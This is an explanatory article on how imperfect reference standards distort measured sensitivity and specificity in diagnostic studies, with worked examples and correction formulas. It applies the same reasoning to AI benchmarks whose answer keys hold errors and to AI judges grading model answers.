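# Correcting for imperfect reference standards: methods from diagnostic test research and their use in AI evaluation

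## What is a reference standard, and what plays that part in AI evaluation?

A reference standard is the method that researchers treat as correct when they measure another test's accuracy. For example, they may evaluate a new test for an infection by comparing its results with those of an established laboratory method on the same patients. The established method usually makes some mistakes, which distort the new test's accuracy figures. Epidemiologists have worked out how large the distortion is, when it can be corrected, and which corrections make it worse. People who evaluate AI models have a similar problem, because they score the models against stored answers, some of which are wrong, or use a second AI model as the grader, which misgrades some of the answers.

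### A test that finds more than its reference

For years, cell culture was the accepted way to detect *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. A laboratory puts the patient's specimen on a layer of living cells, waits two or three days, and looks for the clusters that the bacterium forms inside them. *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (Johnson, Newhall and colleagues, 2002), a set of guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes culture as highly specific, because with the right stain nothing else looks like these clusters. But culture works only if the bacteria are still alive when they reach the laboratory, and it misses many infections.

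Newer tests copy a stretch of the bacterium's DNA or RNA until there is enough of it to detect. They don't need living bacteria, and a single copy of the target can be enough. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of cervical swabs in which culture found 74.7% of infections and one of the DNA-based tests found 85.5%. (The study had to define "infection" somehow, and used a positive result on a different DNA-based test.)

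Suppose now that culture is the reference and a DNA-based test is on trial. A patient has chlamydia, the DNA-based test finds it, and culture doesn't. The study records a false positive, although the new test was right. Bauwens, Stamm and colleagues (1993), in *Diagnosis of Chlamydia trachomatis urethritis in men*, ran such a comparison on 365 men at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. Each man gave a urethral swab for culture and a urine sample for a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which copies DNA. These were the counts:

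| | Culture positive | Culture negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR positive | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| PCR negative | 1 | 325 | 326 |
| Total | 33 | 332 | 365 |

The seven men in the top row who were negative on culture count as false positives for the PCR test. If all seven had chlamydia, the PCR test had no false positives and culture missed seven infections. The table can't show whether they did. Many evaluators of chlamydia tests tried to find out by retesting only the patients on whom the two methods disagreed, a practice that statisticians strongly contested.

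DNA- and RNA-based tests have since replaced culture as the diagnostic gold standard, according to the review *Diagnostic Procedures to Detect Chlamydia trachomatis Infections* (2016). These tests can also miss infections. Some commercial versions failed to detect a Swedish strain that lacked the piece of DNA they targeted.

### The basic terms

The index test is the test whose accuracy a study measures, here PCR on urine, and culture is the reference standard. Many people still write "gold standard", but Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve that term for a reference that never errs. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, think such a reference is unlikely to exist in practice, which is why researchers have moved to the more neutral "reference standard". A reference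 standard that sometimes errs is called imperfect.

Reference standards can be wrong for several reasons. A tumour may be too small to show on a scan, or a different disease may produce the same change in the blood. Sometimes the problem is how the disease is defined. Rutjes and colleagues give the example of appendicitis. A pathologist who examines the removed appendix may find inflammation in a patient who would have recovered without surgery, while a doctor who waited and watched would have recorded no appendicitis. The two references define appendicitis differently, and a researcher has to decide which definition the study is about before asking whether the reference is accurate. Migraine has no defining tissue or blood finding, only criteria that experts have agreed on.

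The table above is a two-by-two table, the standard way to lay out such a study when both methods give a yes-or-no result. Its four cells hold the true positives (32), false positives (7), false negatives (1) and true negatives (325), where "true" and "false" mean only that the index test agreed or disagreed with the reference. Two measures of accuracy come from it:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people with the condition whom the test calls positive: true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Here that is 32/33, or 97%.
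- Specificity (Sp) is the share of people without the condition whom the test calls negative: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives). Here that is 325/332, or 98%.

Both are measured values, and they equal the real sensitivity and specificity only if culture was right about every man. Estimates of prevalence, the share of people who truly have the condition, could also be wrong, whether they come from culture (33 in 365, or 9.0%) or PCR (39 in 365, or 10.7%).

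Youden's J combines the two measures into one number:

J = Se + Sp − 1

J is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive minus the proportion of people without it who test positive. For the PCR test, measured against culture, J is about 0.95. A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that comes out positive for everybody would look excellent on sensitivity alone, which is 100%, but its specificity is 0%, so its J is 0. A coin toss also has a J of 0.

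The last term is conditional independence. Two tests' errors are conditionally independent if, among cases with the same true status, an error by one test doesn't change the probability that the other errs. For example, if culture misses 20 of 100 infected patients, PCR misses 10, and their errors are conditionally independent, then PCR misses about a tenth of the 20 that culture missed, so both tests miss about 2 patients. But a badly taken specimen with hardly any bacteria in it could cause both tests to miss the infection. In the extreme case, all 10 infections that PCR misses are among the 20 that culture misses.

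"Conditionally" here means that we look at whether the tests' errors coincide among patients with the same true status. Two decent tests agree on most patients because both respond to the infection, so their agreement is no sign of shared errors. Johnson and colleagues mention two ways that false positives can coincide. Somebody may mislabel the specimen, or both tests may react to the same harmless organism.

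When both tests get a patient wrong, comparing them does not reveal the error. An infected man who tests negative on both counts as one of the 325 true negatives. Rutjes and colleagues point out that an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on how its errors relate to those of the index test. When the two tests tend to err on the same patients, they agree more often than they should, and the index test looks more accurate than it is.

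### The model as the test, the answer key as the reference

This framework applies to AI evaluation in two ways. In the first, the AI model takes the place of the index test. Developers commonly measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks. The reference standard is the benchmark's answer key, the stored answers or labels that count as right. If the key holds a wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the model is marked wrong, just as the PCR test was when it detected infections that culture missed.

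The analogy with diagnostic testing is closest when the model sorts cases into two classes. Suppose a model flags abusive comments and the answer key consists of labels from human annotators. The condition is then "abusive", prevalence is the share of comments that really are abusive, and the model has a sensitivity and a specificity in exactly the medical sense. As with appendicitis, the definition of the condition causes problems. Two careful annotators may disagree about a sarcastic comment because they define abuse differently, even if neither has made a mistake.

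In this case, the evaluator wants to know how accurate the model is. The relevant corrections adjust an index test's measured sensitivity and specificity for the known error rates of its reference. They require an estimate of how often the answer key is wrong and some idea of whether the model tends to be wrong on the same items.

### The judge as the test, accuracy as the prevalence

Many questions, such as requests for a summary or advice, have many good answers, so a program can't grade responses by matching them to a single stored answer. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats such a judge as a medical test. The answers are the patients, and the condition is being correct. The judge's sensitivity is the share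 of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The prevalence is the share of answers that are truly correct, which is the accuracy of the model under evaluation.

A model's accuracy can be treated as a prevalence, the share of its answers that are correct. An evaluator who estimates it with an AI judge is in the same position as a health department that estimates how common a disease is by surveying people with an imperfect test. The raw share of positives includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. The Rogan-Gladen estimator corrects for this by turning the observed share into an estimate of the true share, given the test's sensitivity and specificity. In one illustration, Lee and colleagues assume a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, which gives a J (sensitivity plus specificity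 minus 1) of 0.6. They also consider a judge that passes everything, which has a J of 0 and gives every model a 100% pass rate.

Lee and colleagues estimate those two numbers from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both the judge and humans have graded. They treat the human grades as the truth and assume that the graders agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The human grades are therefore the reference standard for the judge. This standard may be imperfect too, and if the humans misgrade some of the answers, the estimates of the judge's error rates will also be off.

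| | Medical accuracy study | Model scored against an answer key | AI judge grading a model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test | PCR on urine | The model | The AI judge |
| Reference standard | Culture | The answer key | Human grades in the calibration set |
| Condition | Chlamydia | For example, "this comment is abusive" | "This answer is correct" |
| Prevalence | Share of men infected | Share of comments that are abusive | The model's true accuracy |
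| What the evaluator wants | The index test's accuracy | The model's accuracy | The prevalence |
| Correction | Adjust for the reference's error rates | Adjust for the key's error rates | Rogan-Gladen estimator |

Both problems can occur in one evaluation. A judge may be given the answer key and asked to check whether the model's answer means the same as the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, even a judge that compares the two perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong.

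### When there are more than two possible answers

The first of these matches is less exact for a benchmark with more than two possible answers per question. When a test and a reference are both wrong about a yes-or-no result, they must agree, because there is only one wrong answer. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers, so the model and the answer key can both be wrong and still disagree.

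Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model is right on 80% of them, the answer key is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 760 questions, only the model is wrong on 190, only the key is wrong on 40, and both are wrong on 10. If the questions were yes-or-no, the model's wrong answers would match the key's on all 10 and be counted as correct, for a score of 77.0%. With four options, and wrong choices spread evenly over the other three, only about a third of the 10 would match, for a score of 76.3%. If the answer could be any number, wrong answers would almost never match, and the score would be 76.0%.

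In this example the difference is small compared with the gap between any of these scores and the true 80%. It grows when the key has more errors or the model is weaker. The example also assumes an even spread, which is probably generous. If a popular misconception led both the key's author and the model to the same wrong option, more of the 10 would match.

A second complication is that in most multiple-choice benchmarks, the letters A to D mean something different in every question. No option counts as "positive" throughout, so the model has no sensitivity or specificity in the ordinary sense, and formulas written for two-by-two tables need some adapting. An AI judge that marks answers only as correct or incorrect avoids this problem, however many answers the question allows, because its verdict has just two values.

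### The families of remedies

*A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2009) sorts the published methods into four groups. The first fills in or adjusts for missing results when the reference is acceptable but not every patient received it. The second corrects accuracy figures produced by an imperfect reference. The third builds a reference from several tests, using a fixed rule (a composite reference standard), the consensus of an expert panel, or a statistical model such as latent class analysis, which treats the true status as unobserved. The fourth examines whether the test's results relate to other things that matter, such as later illness or response to treatment, instead of measuring accuracy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, who updated the review ten years later, keep much the same scheme but widen the last group to include studies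 of agreement between tests. They count 51 statistical methods for missing reference results and seven for correcting an imperfect reference. Like Rutjes and colleagues, they place discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the cases where tests disagree, among the methods that combine several tests, and advise against it because its estimates are biased.

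## How does a flawed reference distort measured accuracy?

An imperfect reference puts some patients in the wrong column of the two-by-two table. If its errors are independent of the index test's errors, the index test looks less accurate than it is. Shared errors raise its measured accuracy. The size of the distortion depends on the prevalence as well as on the two tests.

### 10,000 specimens

Suppose a laboratory runs an index test and a reference test on 10,000 specimens, 10% of them infected. The index test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The reference has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%. In practice, researchers wouldn't know these four numbers, but assuming them lets us compare what a study would measure with the truth.

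Assume also that the tests' errors are conditionally independent. The index test then finds 800 of the 1,000 infected specimens, and the reference is positive on three quarters of those, or 600. The same reasoning gives the other expected counts:

| Index test | Reference | Infected | Uninfected | All specimens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 600 | 9 | 609 |
| Positive | Negative | 200 | 441 | 641 |
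| Negative | Positive | 150 | 171 | 321 |
| Negative | Negative | 50 | 8,379 | 8,429 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The researchers see only the last column. The reference is positive on 930 specimens, and the index test is positive on 609 of these, so its measured sensitivity is 65.5% instead of 80%. The reference is negative on 9,070, and the index test is negative on 8,429 of these, so its measured specificity is 92.9% instead of 95%.

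Even a perfect index test would have a measured sensitivity of only 80.6% (750/930) and a measured specificity of 97.2% in this study. Of the 930 specimens that are positive by the reference standard, 180 are uninfected. A perfect test would be negative on all 180, and the researchers would count each one as a missed infection.

The reference is wrong on only 430 of the 10,000 specimens (4.3%), with 250 missed infections and 180 false positives. Yet the measured sensitivity of the original index test is 14.5 percentage points too low. This is because sensitivity comes from the 930 reference-positive specimens alone, and 180 of those (19%) are false positives.

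### The general formulas

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the size of the error for any pair of tests. Measured sensitivity is the probability that the index test is positive when the reference is positive. Two kinds of specimen make up the reference positives, infected ones that the reference caught and uninfected ones that it got wrong:

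P(reference positive) = prevalence × Se of reference + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp of reference)

Under conditional independence, the index test is positive on the infected ones with probability Se and on the uninfected ones with probability 1 − Sp. So

measured Se = [prevalence × Se × Se of reference + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp of reference)] / P(reference positive)

Subtracting this from the true sensitivity leaves a simple expression for the shortfall:

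**true Se − measured Se = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp of reference) × J of index test / P(reference positive)**

The right-hand side is J multiplied by the share of reference positives that are really uninfected. The index test is positive on those specimens at a rate of 1 − Sp instead of Se, and J is the difference between these two rates. In the example, 19.4% of the reference positives are uninfected and J is 0.75, which gives the 14.5 points.

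For specificity, the shortfall depends on the share of reference negatives that are really infected:

**true Sp − measured Sp = prevalence × (1 − Se of reference) × J of index test / P(reference negative)**

Here 250 of 9,070 reference negatives are infected, or 2.8%, and multiplying by 0.75 gives a shortfall of 2.1 points.

A reference's false positives therefore lower the index test's measured sensitivity, and its missed infections lower the measured specificity. If the reference never gives a false positive and the two tests are conditionally independent, measured sensitivity is correct however many infections the reference misses, because the infections it finds are a representative sample of all infections. Chlamydia culture is roughly this kind of reference. If the errors are independent, a study that uses culture as its reference should get the sensitivity of a DNA-based test about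 right but underestimate its specificity.

Because both formulas include J, a good test loses more measured accuracy than a bad one, and a useless test, with a J of 0, loses none. Suppose a second index test also has a sensitivity of 80%, but a specificity of only 70%. Against the same reference, its measured sensitivity is 70.3%, compared with 65.5% for the first test. The second test looks more sensitive because it gives more false positives, and some of them fall on specimens that the reference also wrongly calls positive.

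### Why prevalence matters

People often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test that don't depend on how common the disease is. With an imperfect reference, the measured values do depend on it, as Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) pointed out. This is what happens to the same two tests when only the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity (truly 80%) | Measured specificity (truly 95%) |
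|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.6% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| 90% | 79.8% | 42.8% |

At a prevalence of 1%, 100 of 10,000 specimens are infected, and the reference detects 75 of them. It also gives a false positive on 2% of the 9,900 uninfected specimens, which is 198. Most of the reference positives are therefore uninfected, and measured sensitivity falls sharply. At a prevalence of 90%, the reference misses 2,250 infections and is correctly negative on only 980 specimens. Most of its negatives are therefore infected, and measured specificity falls sharply, while measured sensitivity is almost right.

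Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated studies at prevalences from 0 to 1 in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* and found the same pattern. Uncorrected sensitivity approached its true value as prevalence approached 1, and uncorrected specificity did so as prevalence approached 0.

Many diagnostic studies have low prevalence. Subtil and colleagues illustrate their formulas with values based on studies of chlamydia, tuberculosis and pneumonia: 10% prevalence, a reference with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an index test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the two tests' errors were independent, the index test's measured sensitivity would be about 56% and its measured specificity about 86%.

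*Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard* (Walker, Slipski and Natanzon, 2025) examines a high-prevalence case from cancer research, where the condition to detect was death and 98% of the patients had died. Although the reference had a sensitivity of 99%, it lowered measured specificity from its true value of 100% to below 67%. Among 10,000 such patients, 9,800 have died and the reference misses 98 of them. Only 200 are alive, so about a third of the patients the reference lists as alive are dead.

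Two studies of the same test, using the same reference, can therefore report quite different accuracy if one took its patients from a screening programme and the other from a specialist clinic, even when the test performed equally well in both places.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

All of this assumed that the errors were unrelated. Go back to the 10,000 specimens and suppose instead that the tests share their errors as far as they can. The index test misses 200 infections and the reference misses 250, so all 200 can be among the 250. The reference gives 180 false positives and the index test gives 450, so all 180 can be among the 450. Neither test has become more or less accurate, but the table looks very different:

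| Index test | Reference | Independent errors | Errors shared as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 609 | 930 |
| Positive | Negative | 641 | 320 |
| Negative | Positive | 321 | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 8,429 | 8,750 |

The index test is now positive on every reference-positive specimen, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. Its measured specificity is 8,750/9,070, or 96.5%. Both figures are higher than the true values. The index test actually misses one infection in five, but a researcher who saw only this table would conclude that it misses none.

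Two covariances describe how far the errors coincide. Among infected specimens, the covariance is the probability that both tests are positive minus what it would be under independence, Se × Se of reference. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Among uninfected specimens, it is the probability that both are negative minus Sp × Sp of reference, and it rises from 0 to 0.95 − 0.931 = 0.019. Subtil and colleagues show that these add one term to measured sensitivity:

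**[prevalence × covariance among infected + (1 − prevalence) × covariance among uninfected] / P(reference positive)**

The term for specificity has the same numerator, divided by P(reference negative). When the numerator is positive, each term counteracts the shortfall from the previous formulas. The index test looks too good if the term is larger than the shortfall and too bad if it is smaller.

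The numerator multiplied by 10,000 is the number of specimens that shared errors add to the "both positive" cell. Shared errors also add this number to the "both negative" cell and remove it from each of the two disagreement cells. The number can be at most 321. Measured sensitivity exceeds the true 80% once the number reaches 135, and measured specificity exceeds the true 95% once it reaches 188. Between those points, the study overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. For instance, if the tests shared as many missed infections as possible but their false positives were independent, the number would be 150, and the study would measure a sensitivity of 81.6% and a specificity of 94.6%.

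Errors that a test shares with its reference can lower its measured accuracy as well as raise it. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) argued against earlier claims that positively related errors must lead to overestimates. In their example, the index test and the reference both had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, with a moderate positive dependence between their errors. Measured sensitivity was too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and measured specificity showed the opposite pattern. According to the formulas, if the errors have a covariance of 0.08 (half the largest possible value) both in people with the disease and in people without it, measured sensitivity is too low when prevalence is below one third, and measured specificity is too low when it is above two thirds.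 Between those points, both are too high.

When the reference has no false positives, a weaker correlation between the two tests' errors is enough to inflate measured sensitivity, because false positives in the reference would otherwise lower it. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example with a reference that finds half of all infections and never gives a false positive. If the errors are independent, an index test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has a measured sensitivity of 80%. A correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among the infected raises the measured figure to 96%. Such highly specific references are common in the study of infections, and a high measured sensitivity is most suspect when it comes from one of them.

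The dependence usually comes from some hidden feature of the cases. Subtil and colleagues mention tests that work on a similar biological basis, and tests that detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. According to *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies involving imperfect diagnostic tests* (2016), covariance reaches its maximum when the hidden feature has two values and affects both tests very strongly. Whether a specimen was properly taken is close to such a feature.

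The dependence can also be negative. If one test is good at finding one subgroup of patients and the other is good at finding another, they will miss the same patients less often than chance would predict. In the example, the most extreme negative dependence would lower measured sensitivity to 59.1% and specificity to 92.3%.

The measured sensitivity of this index test can therefore be anything from 59.1% to 100%, depending only on how the errors overlap. The two-by-two table doesn't show the overlap, so researchers need some other reason to believe that the errors are independent, such as knowing that the two tests fail for different reasons. The usual algebraic corrections for a reference's error rates depend on this independence.

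### What this means for answer keys

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* makes a similar argument about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A mistake in the reference data moves a case from one cell of the table to another. Accuracy measures are commonly too low if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference data, and too high if the two sets of mistakes are strongly correlated.

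The specimen example applies unchanged when a model sorts items into two classes. Suppose 10% of 10,000 comments are abusive, and the annotators who wrote the answer key overlooked a quarter of the abusive comments and wrongly marked 2% of the others as abusive. A model that judged every comment correctly would get a measured sensitivity of 80.6%, because the 180 comments wrongly marked as abusive would count as misses. Its developers might spend a long time investigating these apparent misses.

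Most benchmarks report overall accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, which is less easily distorted. Any question with a correct key is graded correctly, so the score can't differ from the true accuracy by more than the key's error rate. On questions with a wrong key, the model loses a point when it gives the right answer and gains an undeserved one when it gives the key's wrong answer. The score is too high if these gains outnumber the losses.

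If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its key is right on 950, a perfect model scores 95%, because it disagrees with the key on the other 50. No model can score higher without repeating some of the key's mistakes. A score of 97% would mean that the model gave the key's wrong answer on at least 20 questions. A model that reproduced the whole key would score 100%, though its true accuracy would be 95%.

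A model could pick up a key's mistakes if the benchmark's questions and stored answers were in its training data and it memorised some of them, or if its developers trained it on labels from the same annotators who wrote the key. If those annotators regularly mistook a harmless slang word for abuse, the model would learn to do the same and be marked correct for it. This is similar to two medical tests sharing the same biological basis. I think it is a more serious worry than random slips in the key, which a model cannot learn unless it has seen the key.

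Errors that a model shares with the answer key matter most when people compare models. If every model's errors are unrelated to the key's, the scores are all too low, but their ranking tends to stay the same. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result for medical tests. In its simulations, an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two index tests' sensitivities or specificities only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

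This could, for example, reverse the ranking of two models on the 1,000-question benchmark. Model A answers 90% of the questions correctly, both where the answer key is right and where it is wrong. It earns 855 points on the 950 questions with a correct key and at most 5 on the other 50, so it scores at most 86.0%. Model B also gets 855 of the 950 right, but repeats the key's wrong answer on all 50 of the others. Its true accuracy is 85.5%, but it scores 90.5%, at least 4.5 percentage points higher than the more accurate Model A.

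## Can accuracy be corrected if the reference's error rates are known?

Provided that the index test and the reference err independently, anyone who knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the index test's true accuracy from the two-by-two table. Gart and Buck published a pair of formulas for this in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published a shorter pair in 1981. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues showed algebraically that the two pairs are equivalent.

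### Working backwards from the table

In the example of 10,000 specimens, the index test is positive on 1,250, and the reference is positive on 609 of those. If none of the 1,250 were infected, the reference would still be positive on 2% of them, or 25, because its specificity is 98%. The actual count is 584 higher. Each infected specimen raises the expected count by 0.73, because the reference is positive on 75% of infected specimens and 2% of uninfected ones. Therefore, 584/0.73 = 800 of the 1,250 specimens are infected.

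The same calculation works for all 10,000. The reference is positive on 930, which is 730 more than the 200 it would give if nobody were infected, and 730/0.73 = 1,000. The index test found 800 of 1,000 infections, so its sensitivity is 80%, the true value. Both counts were divided by 0.73, which is the reference's J, so it cancels out:

**corrected Se = [both positive − index positives × (1 − Sp of reference)] / [reference positives − all specimens × (1 − Sp of reference)]**

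Here that is 584/730 = 0.80. The formula for specificity has the same form:

**corrected Sp = [both negative − index negatives × (1 − Se of reference)] / [reference negatives − all specimens × (1 − Se of reference)]**

This gives (8,429 − 2,187.5) / (9,070 − 2,500) = 6,241.5/6,570 = 0.95, which is also correct.

The first step assumes that the two tests err independently, because it applies the reference's general error rates to the specimens that the index test called positive. If the tests tend to err together, the reference has different error rates in that group.

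The corrected sensitivity of 80% is higher than the reference's own 75%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) points out that an uncorrected study could never show that a new test is better than its reference, because it counts every disagreement against the new test.

### What happens if the assumed rates are slightly wrong

The correction is very sensitive to the reference's specificity when the condition is rare. These are the results for the same table under different assumptions:

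| Assumed specificity of the reference (truly 98%) | Corrected sensitivity of the index test (truly 80%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 98% | 80% |
| 97% | 91% |
| 96% | 105% |

Each percentage point of specificity changes the number of false positives among 10,000 specimens by 100, and the whole calculation depends on an excess of only 730. To estimate a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, researchers would need to run the reference on about 750 specimens known to be uninfected.

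The reference's sensitivity matters much less here. It doesn't appear in the formula for corrected sensitivity, and if researchers took it to be 65% or 85% instead of 75%, the corrected specificity would be 96.3% or 94.0%. The reverse is true when most patients have the condition. A small error in the value assumed for the reference's sensitivity can then make the corrected specificity badly wrong.

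### The 2021 comparison

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet correction with one that Brenner published in 1996. They set prevalence at 30% and chose true accuracy values for both tests, then drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 1,000 patients and checked how close each method's estimates were to the true values. The reference was the better test in one scenario, the index test was better in another, and the two were equally good in a third. When the two tests' errors were independent, the Staquet formulas gave estimates close to the true values in all three scenarios, although samples of more than 200 patients were advisable when the index test was better.

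Brenner's formulas did worse than no correction. Applied to the 10,000 specimens, they turn the measured sensitivity of 65.5% into 53.4%, further from the true 80%, and the measured specificity of 92.9% into 91.4%. The reason is visible in the algebra. In the version that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested, the sensitivity formula is the one for measured sensitivity from the previous section, with measured values in the places where the true ones belong. It therefore applies the reference's errors a second time. (Brenner also proposed formulas for positively correlated tests, which the comparison left out.)

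At prevalences below 10% or above 90%, the Staquet correction could produce sensitivities or specificities below 0 or above 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was about 5 trillion. In a sample of 1,000 patients, 10 of them ill, a reference with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% will be positive on about 108 patients. The formula subtracts 100 from that count and divides by the remaining 8, but chance typically moves the count by about 10 in either direction. The trillions probably come from a sample in which the count was exactly 100 and the computer divided by a rounding error instead of zero. The supplement describes similar problems when the reference's sensitivity or specificity fell below 0.3 with the other at 0.9, giving a J of 0.2 or less.

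Both methods also failed when the tests' errors were related. In one scenario, the index test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the reference had 90% for both, and the covariance was 0.05 among both the ill and the healthy. At a prevalence of 30%, the uncorrected estimates for the index test would be 82% and 85%, and the Staquet formulas would change them to 101% and 89%, both further from the true 80%.

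The correction can thus make an estimate worse when the raw figures are nearly right. In the example of 10,000 specimens, the uncorrected sensitivity is closer to the truth than the corrected one once shared errors add about 60 specimens to the "both positive" cell. If they add 100, the uncorrected sensitivity is 76% and the corrected sensitivity is 94%.

### Two clinical cases

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reanalysed published data. The first set came from a study of 261 HIV patients that compared two ways of detecting high-grade precancerous changes. These were anal cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, and punch biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue. Both tests were positive in 40 patients, only cytology in 22, only biopsy in 22, and neither in 177. Correcting for a biopsy sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91% raises the estimated sensitivity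 of cytology from 65% to 89% and its specificity from 89% to 96%.

A change of this size could alter how doctors use the test, but it depends heavily on the biopsy's specificity being 91%. If the specificity were 89%, the corrected sensitivity would be almost 100%, and if it were 95%, about 75%. The published confidence interval, 79% to 95%, is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the corrected figure were a simple proportion of the 62 biopsy-positive patients. A standard approximation that includes the sampling error in the subtracted terms gives a lower limit of about 69% and an upper limit above 100%, even if the biopsy's error rates are exactly right.

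The second case concerns tooth decay in children. The index tests were a laser pen and a camera that detect fluorescence, and the reference was visual inspection, with an assumed sensitivity of 79.6% and specificity of 79.9% for early lesions without a cavity. The examiner found such lesions in 351 of 383 teeth (92%), and the formula gave an estimated prevalence of 120%. The assumed rates are almost certainly wrong for these teeth, because even if every tooth had a lesion, an examiner with a sensitivity of 79.6% would be very unlikely to find lesions in 92% of them.

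Correction lowered the laser pen's specificity from 81% to 4%. Unlike a prevalence of 120%, a specificity of 4% is possible, but here it is meaningless because it is the ratio of two negative numbers, −1.7 and −46.1. Researchers who use these formulas should therefore check the numerator and denominator as well as the result.

For deeper decay, which visual inspection found in only about 5% of teeth, the corrected sensitivities were 104% for the pen and 109% for the camera. The camera had detected decay in all 21 teeth that were positive on inspection, so its measured sensitivity was 100%. If inspection gives any false positives and the errors are independent, the camera should be negative for some of those teeth, so correction always raises a measured sensitivity of 100% to above 100%. An impossible value may come from wrong error rates, shared errors or chance, and Umemneku Chikere and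 colleagues caution against treating it as proof that the tests are dependent.

### Ranges in place of a single figure

Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018), in *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, worked out the lowest and highest possible values for the index test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known but independence isn't assumed. Their motivation was to evaluate a new marker for acute kidney injury.

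The reference's error rates imply that it gave 180 false positives and missed 250 infections in the 10,000 specimens, but they don't show how the index test classified those 430. At worst, all 180 false positives are among the 609 specimens on which both tests were positive, and the index test also missed all 250 infections. It then found only 429 of the 1,000 infections. At best, all 609 are infected and the index test also found the 250, for a total of 859. Its sensitivity is therefore between 43% and 86%, and the same reasoning puts its specificity between 91% and 96%. Sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together because the index test has 1,250 positives in all, so each additional true positive means one fewer false positive. Obradović shows that using this link gives narrower estimates when the test is later used to measure prevalence.

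The bounds of Emerson and colleagues require exact error rates. Obradović extends them to rates known only approximately by calculating the bounds for every plausible pair of rates and taking the full range of results. If the reference's specificity could be between 97% and 99%, the range for the index test's sensitivity widens to 38–95%. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* describes another way to handle uncertain rates. Researchers specify how plausible each value is, and a computer repeatedly draws values at random and applies the correction, producing a distribution of results. If the correction assumes independence, the distribution depends on that assumption too.

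Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds. One of Obradović's assumptions is that when the reference errs, the index test is at least as likely to make the same error as to be right. This is plausible for two tests that use the same kind of swab. But it is false for the 10,000 specimens, where errors are independent. Applying it to the infected specimens would cut the upper bound on sensitivity to 73%, below the true value of 80%.

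The bounds are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. Obradović applied them to the study behind the US emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid Covid-19 antigen test. The reference was a PCR test, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 100%. Of 460 people with symptoms, 117 were PCR-positive, and the antigen test detected 99 of them, a measured sensitivity of 84.6%. If PCR detects 90% of infections, 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13 of them. Only five PCR-negative people had a positive antigen test, so the antigen test detected at most five of those 13. Its sensitivity in this sample was therefore between 76% (99/130) and 80% (104/130).

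The Staquet formulas would leave the sensitivity at 84.6%, because the reference has no false positives, and would give a specificity of 102%. If the two tests' errors were independent, the antigen test would have found about 11 of the 13 infections the reference missed, which doesn't fit the five positives in the table. A likely explanation is that some swabs picked up no virus, so neither test could detect the infection.

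### Where "known" error rates come from

Researchers ordinarily measure a reference's accuracy against another reference whose accuracy they know, but that accuracy must itself have been measured against another reference, and so on. Obradović lists some ways to avoid this regress. Laboratories can test prepared samples whose contents they know, and autopsies, biopsies or a patient's response to treatment may later reveal the true diagnosis. Statistical methods can also estimate error rates without a perfect reference, but they require other assumptions.

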